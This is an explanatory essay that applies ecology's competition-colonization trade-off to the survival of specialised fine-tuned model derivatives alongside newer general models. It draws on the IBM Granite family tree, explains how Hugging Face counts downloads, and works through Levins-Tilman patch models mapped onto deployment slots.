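# Why specialised fine-tuned models persist alongside general ones: the competition-colonization trade-off applied to open model derivatives

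## What are fine-tuned derivatives, and why is their survival a puzzle?

A large language model produces text using billions of learned numbers called weights. Learning them from scratch takes a lot of computing power and trillions of words of text, so few organisations do it. Some of those organisations publish the weights, which anyone can then download, run and change. A model that others use as a starting point is called a base model, and a model made by changing another model's weights is called a derivative. Developers have made derivatives that flag abusive messages, write in a particular language, play fictional characters, or fit on a laptop.

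Many derivatives are specialists, tuned for a narrow task, field, language or style. A generalist is meant to serve most tasks without further training. New generalists appear every few months, and they can often do much of an older specialist's job. Yet specialists stay in circulation, and developers keep making more. Ecologists have long asked a similar question about how weaker species survive alongside stronger ones.

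### Four ways to derive a model

IBM's Granite models are a convenient example because the company documents them well. *Granite-3.1-8B-Base* has 8.1 billion weights and supports twelve languages. IBM trained it on about 12 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, code, academic writing, books and mathematics. It had no safety training. IBM offers it partly as a starting point for users to build specialised models.

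In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced the family trees of models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of open models. Their tree for granite-3.1 contains the base model and 146 derivatives, spread over five generations. Eighteen of the derivatives come directly from the base: five fine-tunes and 13 quantizations. Only two of these, both fine-tunes, have descendants, so the remaining 128 derivatives descend from those two. The root of the tree is probably the 8-billion-weight model, since its page listed similar numbers in March 2026 (four fine-tunes and 13 quantizations).

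Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller and usually narrower set of data. As in the original training, the developer runs examples through the model, measures how far its output is from the desired output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The result is usually a complete new set of weights, as large as the old one. IBM fine-tuned the base model on instructions and long documents to make Granite 3.1 8B Instruct, which answers requests. It then fine-tuned Instruct to make *Granite Guardian 3.1 8B*, a grandchild of the base. Guardian reads a message from a user or another model and gives a yes-or-no verdict on a risk, such as violent content, an attempt to make a model ignore its safety rules, or a claim that the source documents do not support. It is a specialist in a strict sense, because IBM permits its use only for this kind of scoring and trained and tested it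 only in English.

An adapter achieves something similar without rewriting the whole model. In the commonest kind, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, the developer leaves a weight matrix *W* as it is and learns a small correction to it:

*W′* = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, then *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, where *r* is a small number that the developer chooses. Granite's 8-billion-weight model contains matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, or about 16.8 million numbers each. With *r* = 16, the correction to one of these takes 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. IBM publishes adapters of this kind that users can layer on top of Guardian for more specific jobs. An adapter file is useless without its base, so the course notes *Model Publishing & Model Cards* (2026) tell students to record the exact base model and revision. The notes use "merged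 model" for an adapter permanently folded into its base, but merging has a different meaning below.

Quantization stores a model's weights at lower precision so that the model can run on cheaper hardware. IBM's *granite-3.1-8b-instruct* has 8.1 billion weights. At 16 bits, or two bytes, each, they should take up about 16.2 gigabytes, and the model takes up 16.3. The smallest file in Quant Factory's *granite-3.1-8b-instruct-GGUF* holds the same model in 3.17 gigabytes, with some loss of accuracy. This copy can run on more machines, but it hasn't been trained for a new task. Much quantization is redistribution of this sort, in which a third party such as Quant Factory republishes someone else's model in a format that is easier to run.

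Merging combines the weights of two or more existing models, in the simplest case by averaging each weight across the models. It needs no further training, but the models normally have to share an architecture. The granite-3.1 tree contains no merges, but Hugging Face's *Model Cards* gives the example of a model merged from InfinityRP-v1-7B and a version of a model called Layla. A merged model has more than one parent, so a family graph that includes one is no longer a tree, though Laufer and colleagues found merges considerably rarer than the other kinds of derivative.

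### What a hub does, and what it counts as a download

A hub is a website where people store, find and download models. Laufer and colleagues counted 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, and Hugging Face (2026) reported more than two million in its spring review of open-source AI. Each model has its own repository, a folder with a revision history, and normally a model card, the page on which the publisher describes it. If the publisher names the model's parent on the card, the hub classifies the relation as a fine-tune, an adapter, a quantization or a merge, and links the two in a family tree. A derivative whose publisher never named its parent appears in no tree, so any count of derivatives, including the 146 for granite-3.1, is a minimum.

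Publishers can also link to a newer version, and the hub displays the link as a notice on the old model's page. IBM has done this for the 3.1 base, whose notice points to Granite 3.3. The notice does not remove the old weights.

Researchers rely heavily on the download count the hub shows for each model because little else is public, but the count is easy to misread. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the hub counts every request for certain "query files", by default a small configuration file called config.json. This includes HEAD requests, which a program can use to check that its stored copy of a file is current without fetching the file again. A server that makes this check each time it restarts could add a hundred downloads in a week and fetch the weights only once. The figures in Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* also include repeat downloads by the same user, and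 Hugging Face acknowledges that automated systems inflate the counts of small models. The most downloaded model in the data of Laufer and colleagues was a detector of explicit images. That may well reflect heavy use in content moderation, but a few busy services could produce the same count as thousands of users.

The count can also miss real use. In the forum thread *HuggingFace model downloads are not counted*, a developer reported that downloads of a model were not counted until the developer added an unrelated dummy configuration file. Software Mansion has a function, *triggerHuggingFaceDownloadCounter()*, solely to raise the counter when the company's software fetches one of its own models. On Replicate, a service that runs models for its customers, IBM's *granite-3.1-8b-instruct* had accumulated about 778,000 runs, but requests sent to Replicate are not requests to the hub. Redistributed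 copies also have separate counters. LM Studio's *granite 3.1 8b instruct by Ibm-Granite*, one of 29 quantizations of that model, showed 2,046 downloads in a month in the spring of 2026, none of which appear in IBM's figure.

Download counts can also fall from one day to the next, which surprised a researcher who recorded them daily. The answer in the thread *Model download statistics* was that the usual figure covers only the last 30 days. Users have also seen the separate all-time figure fall, as the thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* records, and outsiders cannot tell whether the cause is a correction or a fault. A high monthly count is therefore fair evidence that some programs still load a model, but a low count is much weaker evidence that none do, because a copy on a company's own server can run for years without contacting the hub.

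### Why specialists ought to disappear

General models go out of date quickly. When IBM released Granite 3.1 in December 2024, it reported that the 8-billion-weight Instruct model beat most open models of its size on a standard set of academic tests. Granite 3.3 and 4.0 followed in 2025. In April 2026 IBM released Granite 4.1, whose 8-billion-weight model consistently matched or outperformed a 32-billion-weight 4.0 model. By August it had released Granite 4.2, which works through problems step by step before it acts, according to *Granite 4.2 brings native reasoning to enterprise agents*. A specialised model fine-tuned from Granite 3.1 is still based on weights released in 2024.

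Ecology gives a reason to expect such a specialist to vanish. The competitive exclusion principle holds that two species which depend on the same limited resource, under constant conditions, cannot live together indefinitely. The ecologist Garrett Hardin summarised it in 1960 as "complete competitors cannot coexist". Even a slight advantage is enough, because it compounds. If one species multiplies 1% faster than the other in each generation, the ratio between them grows about 21,000-fold in a thousand generations, and in a habitat of fixed size the faster one crowds out the slower. The Russian biologist Georgy Gause demonstrated competitive exclusion in the 1930s with two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, which he kept on a steady supply of food. *P. caudatum* led at first, but *P. aurelia* recovered and drove it to extinction.

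For models, the limited resource is the deployment slot, meaning a user or application that has a particular task and constraints and runs one model at a time. Suppose a new generalist does the task in some slot slightly better than the specialist already there, at the same cost. The user has a reason to switch. If all the specialist's other users are in the same position, it ends up with no slots. Each improvement in general models should therefore remove more specialists, until the only ones left are those whose tasks no generalist does well.

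Yet Hugging Face found that the number of models on its hub nearly doubled in about a year, and that users were increasingly making derivatives instead of only using finished models. Alibaba's Qwen model family alone had more than 113,000 derivatives.

Species in nature often don't follow the principle. Many species of plankton coexist in the same stretch of open sea on a handful of resources, and ecologists have spent decades working out which of the principle's conditions does not hold there. The same question applies to models. Two slots with the same task may differ in hardware or budget, so that a specialist and a generalist hardly compete. The generalist may be better at almost everything except the one thing the specialist does. Or it may be better at that too, but not have reached the user yet.

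There may also be less to explain than it seems, because the totals count published models whether or not anyone still uses them. The hub would keep growing even if everyone abandoned each new derivative within a month, because the weights would stay on the site.

### Three senses of persistence

Whether specialists "persist" depends on which of three meanings is used. A model persists in availability if people can still obtain copies of its weights. It persists in use if people or applications still run it. A specialisation persists by re-creation if the old weights fall out of use but someone builds the same speciality again on a newer base model.

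Guardian shows how much persistence in availability, in use and of a speciality can differ. Guardian 3.1 was clearly still available in March 2026, when anyone could download it, although its page carried a notice pointing to version 3.3. Whether it was still in use is uncertain. The page showed 427 downloads in the previous month, but given how the hub counts, those could have come from working safety filters, researchers comparing old models, or automated checks. The speciality has continued, since in April 2026 IBM released Guardian 4.1, a "direct replacement" for 3.3 that it had fine-tuned on the new Granite 4.1 base. If the last user of Guardian 3.1 moved to 4.1, the old model would have no users, but its weights would still be on the hub and IBM would still be publishing a Granite model that detects risks.

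But a model can stay in use after its replacement is released. In October 2026, six months after Guardian 4.1 appeared, the blog post *How to use a "guardrail" model with Mini Me* (k33g, 2026) showed readers how to set up a compressed copy of Guardian 3.2 as a filter for another model. The post concerns very small models that run on a user's own machine. This version of Guardian 3.2 has about 3 billion weights and Guardian 4.1 has 8 billion, so the newer model may have been too large for this use. The tutorial shows only that someone was still using the older version, which the monthly download count cannot show.

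A model can also remain in use after it stops being available. A publisher may delete a repository while a company keeps running the copy it downloaded the year before.

The competition-colonization trade-off is one of ecology's explanations for why species coexist when we would expect one to exclude the other. In this explanation, a species that loses every direct contest can still survive alongside the winner if it reaches empty sites sufficiently faster than the winner.

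## How can a weaker competitor survive in the ecological model?

The explanation works only if there are always some empty sites for the faster species to reach. Ecologists call a site a patch, which can be a boulder on a shore, an animal that a parasite infects, or the space one tree occupies in a forest. In the basic model, all patches are alike and each holds at most one species at a time.

### Why some patches are always empty

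The model goes back to Levins and Culver (1971), in *Regional Coexistence of Species and Competition between Rare Species*, who built on an earlier model of a single species. Suppose the species occupies a fraction *p* of the patches. Each occupied patch produces colonists at rate *c*, the colonization rate, and becomes empty at rate *m*, the loss rate. In the notation ecologists now use, the occupied fraction changes over time as

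d*p*/d*t* = *cp*(1 − *p*) − *mp*

The first term is the gain and the second is the loss. Colonists land on patches at random, so only the share 1 − *p* that land on empty patches add to the gain. The two terms balance when *p* = 1 − *m*/*c*, which leaves a fraction *m*/*c* of the patches empty. If occupied patches empty at half the rate they produce colonists, half of all patches are empty at any moment, although the species could live in every one. The set of empty patches keeps changing.

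Levins and Culver were trying to explain why predatory ant species in Colorado shared small-scale habitats less often than expected, even though all the species were rare and should hardly ever have met. In their model, one species' presence on a patch could raise the other's risk of dying out there or make it harder for the other to settle. Suppose each species would occupy 1% of the patches on its own. One can then exclude the other from the whole region if it roughly doubles the other's extinction rate wherever they meet. A rare species is this vulnerable because its colonization rate is barely above its loss rate. With weaker interference, both species can persist on identical patches.

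In Levins and Culver's model, either species could harm the other. In 1980 the ecologist Alan Hastings studied a stricter case, in which one species always beats the other. Tilman extended this ranking to any number of species in *Competition and biodiversity in spatially structured habitats* (1994). Robert May and Martin Nowak independently arrived at the same mathematics for strains of a parasite, with hosts as the patches.

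### Two species on identical patches

Call the better competitor species 1 and the weaker one species 2. When a colonist of species 1 lands on a patch that species 2 holds, it takes the patch over immediately. Species 1 can therefore treat such a patch as if it were empty, and its equation is the same as if it lived alone:

d*p*₁/d*t* = *c*₁*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) − *mp*₁

Species 2 has a harder time:

d*p*₂/d*t* = *c*₂*p*₂(1 − *p*₁ − *p*₂) − *mp*₂ − *c*₁*p*₁*p*₂

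Colonists of species 2 succeed only on patches that neither species holds, so the first term contains 1 − *p*₁ − *p*₂. The middle term is ordinary loss, at the same rate *m* as for species 1. The last term is displacement by species 1, whose colonists arrive at any given patch at rate *c*₁*p*₁ and take over any patch that species 2 holds.

To see when species 2 can survive, let species 1 settle at its equilibrium of 1 − *m*/*c*₁ and then introduce species 2 on a few patches. A fraction *m*/*c*₁ of all patches is empty, so each patch of species 2 founds new ones at rate *c*₂*m*/*c*₁. It empties at rate *m*, and species 1 takes it over at rate *c*₁(1 − *m*/*c*₁), which is *c*₁ − *m*. These two loss rates add up to exactly *c*₁. Species 2 therefore spreads if *c*₂*m*/*c*₁ is greater than *c*₁, or

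*c*₂ > *c*₁²/*m*

Dividing both sides by *c*₁ gives *c*₂/*c*₁ > *c*₁/*m*, so species 2 must colonize more than *c*₁/*m* times as fast as species 1. This ratio is the number of new patches that one patch of species 1 would found in an otherwise empty landscape before being lost. If it is 2, species 1 fills half the landscape and species 2 must colonize more than twice as fast. If it is 10, species 1 fills 90% and species 2 must colonize more than ten times as fast.

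When the condition holds, species 2 settles at *p*₂ = *m*/*c*₁ − *c*₁/*c*₂. If *m* = 0.1, *c*₁ = 0.2 and *c*₂ = 0.8 per year, species 2 survives because *c*₂ is twice the threshold of 0.2²/0.1 = 0.4. Species 1 occupies half of the patches, species 2 occupies a quarter, and the remaining quarter is empty. Species 2 can lose any patch it holds, but it gains new patches as fast as it loses old ones. Each year it gains 5% of the landscape and loses 2.5% to ordinary deaths and 2.5% to species 1.

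### Why disturbance removes the better competitor first

Fires, storms and other disturbances raise the loss rate. In the example, with *c*₁ and *c*₂ unchanged, the result is:

| Loss rate *m* | Better competitor | Better colonizer | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

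Both species have the same loss rate, *m*, but the better competitor can replace its losses only while *m* is below its colonization rate of 0.2. The better colonizer can persist until *m* reaches 0.8, and it loses fewer patches to displacement as its rival declines. Between 0.05 and 0.2, both species are present and the share of empty patches stays at *c*₁/*c*₂, so the colonizer gains whatever share the competitor loses as *m* rises. At a loss rate of 0.05 or below, the better competitor leaves so few gaps that the colonizer can't replace its losses and dies out.

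Permanent habitat loss has a similar effect. Suppose a fraction *h* of the patches remains, the destroyed patches are scattered at random, and colonists that land on them die. Species 1 then settles at *h* − *m*/*c*₁ of the original landscape. With *m* back at 0.1, destroying a quarter of the patches cuts species 1 from 0.5 to 0.25, while species 2 rises from 0.25 to about 0.31. Destroying half eliminates species 1, and species 2 rises to 0.375. Species 1 disappears when the destroyed share equals the share it used to occupy, even though it occupied only half of the destroyed patches. Sean Nee and Robert May showed in 1992, with a two-species model of this kind, that habitat destruction can eliminate the better competitor while making the weaker one more common.

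The loss can take a long time. Tilman, May and colleagues (1994), in *Habitat destruction and the extinction debt*, found that even moderate destruction could cause the dominant species to die out in the remaining habitat generations later. As more habitat disappeared, other species would follow in order from the best competitor to the poorest. They called these delayed extinctions a debt. In the example, the delay arises because new patches offset most of the losses. If 60% of the patches disappear, species 1 can still found up to 0.08 new patches a year for each one it holds, while losing 0.1. It is bound to die out, but in the later stages its numbers halve only about every 35 years, or three and a half times the average life of an occupied patch. Someone surveying the landscape soon after the destruction would still find it.

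These predictions depend on how habitat is destroyed. Loehle, in *Habitat Destruction and the Extinction Debt Revisited*, pointed out that in the equations, destruction wastes a fixed share of every species' colonists. This is realistic if roads and houses are scattered through a forest at about the distance seeds travel, but not if someone clears one large block. Loehle imagined destroying a block of 30 by 30 cells in the middle of a 100 by 100 grid. The block covers 9% of the grid, but only the cells along its edge lose many colonists, and the overall reduction is about 0.66%. Repeated patchy damage, such as slash-and-burn farming, differs from both cases because the sites recover. Loehle treated it as a higher loss rate and concluded that it would harm good competitors even more.

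Other models reverse the order of extinction. Mouquet, Matthiessen and colleagues (2011) also found delayed extinctions, but in their model habitat destruction hurt the weaker competitors more and sometimes even helped the best ones. They considered this a good match for field studies. Disturbance therefore does not always hurt the best competitors most, because that result depends on the trade-off and the assumptions around it.

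### Fitting in more than two species

With many species, each one can take patches from all weaker competitors and loses patches to all stronger ones. Number them from the best competitor to the worst. The equation for species *i* becomes

d*pᵢ*/d*t* = *cᵢpᵢ*(1 − *p*₁ − … − *pᵢ*) − *mpᵢ* − (*c*₁*p*₁ + … + *cᵢ*₋₁*pᵢ*₋₁)*pᵢ*

Every species now has to be sufficiently faster than the ones above it. Miller, Clenet and colleagues (2024), in *Coexistence of many species under a random competition–colonization trade-off*, express this as a chain of thresholds. Counting only the species that survive, each one sets the threshold that the next must exceed:

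*Lᵢ* = *cᵢ*²/*Lᵢ*₋₁, starting from *L*₀ = *m*

For the best competitor, this gives *c*₁²/*m*, the condition already derived. Any weaker competitor with a colonization rate between *cᵢ* and *Lᵢ* goes extinct. Ecologists call this interval the niche shadow of species *i*.

In the example, species 1 has a shadow from 0.2 to 0.4. Species 2, at 0.8, has one from 0.8 to 1.6, so a third species needs a colonization rate above 1.6. For each new species to occupy half the patches that the better competitors leave, the rate must quadruple each time, from 0.2 to 0.8, 3.2, 12.8 and so on. The tenth species would need a rate of about 52,000 a year.

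More species can coexist if their rates are closer together, because a species that only just clears its own threshold excludes weaker competitors over only a narrow range of rates above its own. If species 2 had a rate of 0.44 instead of 0.8, a third species could survive with any rate above 0.484. In principle, any number of species can fit into a limited range. But the spacing has to be precise, and a slight change in the rates can eliminate many of them. The chance that every member of a given set survives also falls exponentially as the set gets larger. These problems made the trade-off look like a poor explanation for how dozens of species coexist in a meadow or forest.

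Miller and colleagues calculated how many species in a random pool would survive, rather than whether all of them could. They drew colonization rates at random and ranked slower colonizers as better competitors. They tried pools of two to more than a thousand species and four very different distributions of rates. On average, about half the species survived, whatever the size of the pool. They found that a binomial distribution was a good approximation for the number of survivors. For a pool of 20, it gives a chance of about one in half a million that all 20 survive, but losing nearly all of them is also extremely unlikely.

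About half the species survive because each survivor excludes, on average, one other. A survivor excludes weaker competitors whose colonization rates fall in its shadow, the range just above its own rate. When rates are close together, the shadow extends about as far above a species' rate as that rate lies above the minimum it needed to survive. Adding species to the pool adds shadows but shortens each one, so the average stays at one exclusion per survivor. If the rates come from a uniform distribution, the best competitor excludes no other species in half of all cases, exactly one in a quarter, and exactly two in an eighth. Good competitors and good colonizers are about equally likely to survive. Extinction leaves the survivors' rates more evenly spaced than a random selection would be, which produces the spacing that Tilman's model requires.

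If the species arrive one at a time and can keep trying to invade, the same ones survive in the end, whatever order they arrive in. If every newcomer is a new species that gets only one chance, diversity still has no upper limit, but it grows much more slowly, with the logarithm of the number of attempted invasions.

There are reasons not to take the one-half literally. In a review of the work, *Assembly in metacommunities driven by a competition-colonization tradeoff*, De Laender (2023) warned against extrapolating it to other systems and asked what would happen where early arrival gives a lasting advantage, which it does not in the basic model. The equations also treat the landscape as infinitely divisible. *Competition and species packing in patchy environments* (2002) reports that with a finite number of sites *N*, the number of species in this model grows only in proportion to log *N*,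 and most of them cluster near the top of the competitive ranking.

### Can newcomers evict an occupant?

The most disputed assumption is that a new arrival from the better competitor can take over an occupied patch. A seed that lands under a mature tree has to wait for the tree to die, even if the seed belongs to a species that would win as an adult.

Without eviction, the trade-off no longer lets both species survive. Suppose both can settle only on empty patches. Each species then grows only while the share of empty patches exceeds its *m*/*c*, which in the example is 0.5 for species 1 and 0.125 for species 2. Species 2, the better colonizer, keeps spreading until only an eighth of the patches are empty. That is too few for species 1, which dies out because it cannot use its competitive advantage to take patches from species 2.

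Yu and Wilson (2001), in *The competition-colonization trade-off is dead*, studied a more realistic version of the model, in which young plants compete for the sites that dead adults leave behind. In this version too, a trade-off between competition and colonization could not maintain coexistence by itself. Species could coexist if patches were dense in some places and sparse in others, because a species whose offspring travel far can do well where patches are sparse, and one that produces more offspring can do well where they are dense. Yu and Wilson suspected that trade-offs of this kind, between stages of colonization, were far more common in nature than the one between competition and colonization.

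Connolly and Muko (2003) noted that models of animals that live attached to the seabed had mostly assumed either that adults could never be displaced or that a dominant species always displaced its inferiors. Actual organisms can fall between these extremes. In *Coexistence in a metacommunity*, Calcagno, Mouquet and colleagues (2006) let the occupant sometimes resist displacement, which they called "preemption". They also dropped the assumption that the better competitor wins every contest.

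The effect of preemption is easiest to see by adding one number to the two-species model. Let *e* be the chance that a colonist of species 1 evicts species 2 from a patch on which it lands. The original model has *e* = 1, and the model without eviction has *e* = 0. Species 2 can now invade if

*c*₂ > *c*₁[1 + *e*(*c*₁/*m* − 1)]

With *m* = 0.1 and *c*₁ = 0.2, halving the chance of eviction from 1 to 0.5 lowers the colonization rate species 2 needs to survive from 0.4 to 0.3. If *c*₂ is 0.8, both species still survive, but species 1 now holds about 14% of the patches and species 2 about 71%.

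Less eviction also hurts species 1, because it takes over its rival's patches less often. In this example, once *e* is below 0.5, species 2 can drive species 1 out if it colonizes fast enough. At *e* = 0.25, the two coexist only if *c*₂ is between 0.25 and 0.30. Species 2 dies out if it is slower than that, and eliminates species 1 if it is faster. Calcagno and colleagues called the upper boundary a limit to dissimilarity, which the original model does not have.

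The threshold changes if species 1 is also a good colonizer. With *c*₁ = 1 and *m* = 0.1, species 2 would need a colonization rate above 10 under full eviction. If only one eviction attempt in ten succeeds, it needs a rate above 1.9, and no colonizer is fast enough to drive species 1 out. This is consistent with Calcagno and colleagues' conclusion that preemption can make coexistence more likely. They expected this when species are not strongly limited in their ability to colonize and the better competitor does not always win. Weakening the competitive ranking alone made coexistence less likely.

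The mathematician Frederick Adler quantified this in *Commentary on Calcagno et al. (2006)* (Adler, 2006). His version of the model also let death rates differ between species and made the outcome of contests depend partly on chance. Two species picked at random coexisted with a probability of 0.115 without preemption and 0.284 when the occupant usually kept its patch. But he warned that picking more species with low colonization rates would reverse the result.

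The trade-off fails if occupants are completely secure, as Yu and Wilson argued, but Calcagno and colleagues showed that it can still work when occupants are quite hard to displace. Whether it works in a particular system depends on how often a better newcomer displaces an occupant, and Adler called for measurements of that rate.

### What experiments and field studies support

Sousa (1979) followed three species of red algae on intertidal boulders that typically appear midway through recovery from a disturbance. Over two one-year periods, more local populations died out or became newly established than stayed the same size. The algae persisted across the boulder field by colonizing openings that disturbances had recently created. This supports the idea of constant turnover and empty patches, though turnover alone does not prove that better colonizers are worse competitors.

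*Competition–colonization dynamics in experimental bacterial metacommunities* tests the mechanism more directly, in a laboratory experiment with two strains of *Pseudomonas* bacteria. The researchers set the strength of the trade-off and the colonization rates themselves, and produced the full range of coexistence conditions that the theory predicts. They also tested responses to habitat destruction. The experiment confirms that the mechanism can operate in living organisms, but it does not show how often the trade-off arises naturally, since the researchers imposed it.

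Field evidence for the trade-off is mixed. Researchers have reported it in plants, fungi, birds and insects, but Cadotte and colleagues (2006) noted that many field studies had failed to detect it. Differences between locations may hide it, or it may not exist in the form modellers assume.

Some of the disagreement may come from comparing different things. In *Breaking down the components of the competition-colonization trade-off*, Ilia Ferzoco of the University of Toronto Mississauga argued that the relationship between competitive and colonizing ability should depend on how a species disperses and what researchers mean by a good competitor. A good competitor may suppress its neighbours or tolerate them, and a species that does one well may not do the other well. Dispersal can be passive, as with seeds carried by wind, or active, as with flying insects. A plant that makes many light seeds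 may give each seedling little to live on, which produces a trade-off, but a large insect might both fly further and fight better. Ferzoco's framework is a guide for designing tests and doesn't establish how common the trade-off is.

Even where competition and colonization both matter, they may explain only part of what happens. In *Multiple Mechanisms Required to Predict Grass Community Composition*, Catford, Graham and colleagues (2026) used an experiment at Cedar Creek in Minnesota, where Tilman and a colleague had sown five common grasses in 1986. The grasses grew alone or in mixtures of two, three or five, on soils that ranged from poor to rich in nitrogen. Catford and colleagues tried to predict how much of each grass each mixture would contain six years later, using measured traits and how the grasses grew alone, without fitting the model to the mixtures.

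The model combined four mechanisms: competition for nitrogen, dispersal and colonization, differences in where and when the grasses grow, and population growth rates. Eleven attributes, such as seed production and rooting depth, represented these mechanisms. Switching the attributes on and off in every possible combination gave 2,048 versions of the model. The full version explained about 65% of the variation in the mixtures.

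Among versions with two mechanisms, the best ones most often combined competition and colonization. But good predictions required at least three of the four mechanisms, and it made little difference which three. Catford and colleagues concluded that an ecological model's success may not reveal which mechanisms matter most, because a different set could have predicted the outcome equally well. Their study supports competition and colonization as useful parts of an explanation, at least for five grasses at one site, but gives no reason to think that the trade-off between them is sufficient.

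### Specialists and colonizers are different things

The competitor and the colonizer in the model do not correspond to a specialist and a generalist, in either order. Specialisation concerns which patches a species can use, and the model's patches are all identical, so there is nothing to specialise in. Competitive ability determines which species ends up with a patch that both can use, and the colonization rate determines how quickly a species spreads to new patches.

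*A Spatially Explicit Model for Competition among Specialists and Generalists* (Lanchier and Neuhauser, 2006) examines specialisation separately. Its landscape is divided equally between two types of habitat. One specialist can live in each type, and a generalist can live in both. No species can evict another, and all have the same death rate. If offspring can land anywhere, half of each specialist's offspring land in the wrong habitat, so the specialists drive out the generalist only when their birth rate is more than twice the generalist's. If it is less than twice the generalist's, the generalist drives out both specialists. There is no stable outcome in which all three survive.

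A specialist that can use only a tenth of the sites would need more than ten times the generalist's birth rate to invade if its offspring scattered at random. But Lanchier and Neuhauser found that when each habitat came in large blocks and offspring stayed close to their parents, a specialist needed a birth rate only slightly higher than the generalist's. In their simulations, the generalist persisted for a long time along the boundaries between blocks, where specialists were scarce.

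The evidence is mixed on whether specialists also tend to be good competitors or poor colonizers. In land snails and European birds, specialists tend to disperse less than generalists. But species that specialise in sparse or short-lived habitats may disperse well, presumably because they would otherwise die out.

*Ecological strategies in stable and disturbed environments depend on species specialisation* (Büchi and Vuilleumier, 2016) used simulations to find which combinations of traits survive. The landscape had 625 cells with varying conditions, each with room for 100 individuals. Every run began with 100 species with random traits. A specialist produced more young than a generalist in its ideal conditions and far fewer elsewhere. Species that invested more in competitiveness invested less in reproduction. In each step, disturbance wiped out all life in 0%, 1% or 25% of the cells. Büchi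 and Vuilleumier recorded which species remained after 1,000 steps.

Büchi and Vuilleumier found no fixed link between specialisation and the other traits. Without disturbance, the surviving specialists included both good and poor dispersers, while the generalists tended to disperse little. With heavy disturbance and long-lived adults, the generalists dispersed further than the specialists and invested more in reproduction, much like the colonizer in the two-species model. When all species could disperse only short distances and no adults survived from one generation to the next, the generalists were less competitive than the specialists. This difference disappeared when adults lived long and there was no disturbance.

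Adults in these simulations could not be displaced, so the results do not test the Hastings–Tilman mechanism. The results also depend on the starting pool of species. With 1,000 species, there were enough specialists to cover every kind of habitat, and they drove the generalists to extinction. But the simulations do show that a specialist may be the better competitor, the better colonizer, both or neither. Finding out which requires separate measurements of how well it wins patches and how quickly it reaches new ones, under the level of disturbance it faces.

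## What does the model predict for fine-tuned derivatives?

To apply the equations to AI, replace the boulders and trees with jobs that people want a model to do. A clinic that wants to sort its incoming letters by department is one deployment slot, and whichever model does the sorting occupies it. The terms translate as follows:

| In the equations | In ecology | For AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | A site that holds one species at a time | A deployment slot: one user or application with a particular task and constraints |
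| Colonization | Offspring settle on an empty site | Someone adopts a model in a slot that had none |
| Loss | The occupants of a site die | The user abandons the model, leaving the slot empty |
| Displacement | A better competitor takes over an occupied site | The user switches to another model |
| Species 1 | The better competitor | The specialist, which wins any slot that suits it |
| Species 2 | The better colonizer | The generalist, which reaches new slots faster |

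The last two rows are assumptions, since a specialist need not be the better competitor or the slower colonizer. It is reasonable to expect a specialist to win at the task its developer trained it for, and a generalist to spread faster because most people start with a well-known model. Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026), in *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, found that 0.0015% of the models on Hugging Face, or about 30 out of two million, accounted for 95% of downloads. In the family of one 3-billion-weight Qwen model, the official base and instruction-tuned versions accounted for more than 80% of downloads. Downloads are a poor measure of how many slots a model holds, but figures this lopsided suggest that few people look far beyond the default.

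The example below keeps the earlier rates of *m* = 0.1, *c*₁ = 0.2 for the specialist and *c*₂ = 0.8 for the generalist. These make more sense as monthly rates here, because a year is a long time for an AI model. This doesn't change the equilibrium, which depends only on the ratios between the rates. If every slot suits the specialist, it holds half of them at equilibrium, the generalist holds a quarter, and a quarter are empty.

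The equations fit AI models badly in two ways. First, they assume that every new adoption comes from an existing one, as when users recommend a model or push it up a download ranking. But a company can also announce a model that nobody uses yet, and some people will try it. Suppose that each month, announcements alone bring the specialist into 1% of the slots it does not already hold. It would then hold about 9% of all slots (0.01/0.11) even if no user ever passed it on, and it could not die out while the announcements continued. The survival thresholds below therefore apply only to models that spread mainly through existing use.

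The other is that the number of slots keeps growing. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models through one interface. Its traffic grew from around 50 billion to over 250 billion tokens a day between January and April 2025. Traffic can grow without new slots, but many of the slots were probably new. Growth in the number of slots has the same effect on a model's share as a higher loss rate. If the number grows by 5% a month, the effective loss rate is 0.15, so the specialist's share falls from a half to a quarter and the generalist's rises from a quarter to a half. At 10% growth, the specialist's share falls towards zero, although its number of users can still rise.

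### Has anyone fitted the model to AI?

No published study appears to have fitted the competition-colonization equations to AI models, so the numbers here are illustrations of the mechanism, not estimates. Laufer and colleagues list competition, niche formation and population dynamics as subjects for future work. They found that the ten largest model families grew along S-curves, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. But the number of models in a family does not show which slots they took or which models held those slots before.

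The closest thing to a fitted model of adoption is by Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*. They took a formula for how a scientific paper gathers citations and fitted it to the number of fine-tunes that developers had made from each base model. After *t* months, that number is

*N*(*t*) = exp[*λ*Φ((ln *t* − *μ*)/*σ*)] − 1

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. The parameter *μ* sets how soon adoption takes off, *σ* sets how long it continues, and *λ* sets the eventual total, which is *e*^*λ* − 1. A base model with *λ* = 5 would end up with about 147 fine-tunes. The formula fitted most base models reasonably well, but for a minority with sudden jumps it produced unrealistic values, with *λ* as high as ten million. Each base model has its own curve, no term represents one model taking a slot from another, and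 the total can never fall. The formula therefore cannot show whether a specialist survives alongside a generalist.

Other researchers have applied different parts of biology to AI models. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, used population genetics to study models that learn from the output of earlier models. Rare capabilities can disappear by chance over the generations, as rare gene variants do in a small population, and adding real data works like immigration. That work concerns what models inherit, whereas the trade-off concerns which slots they hold. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) is closer to the trade-off because it treats model lineages as a Darwinian population whose members people copy, deploy or abandon. But it assumes that the deployment environment stays roughly constant,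 which is hard to reconcile with the release of new generalists every few months.

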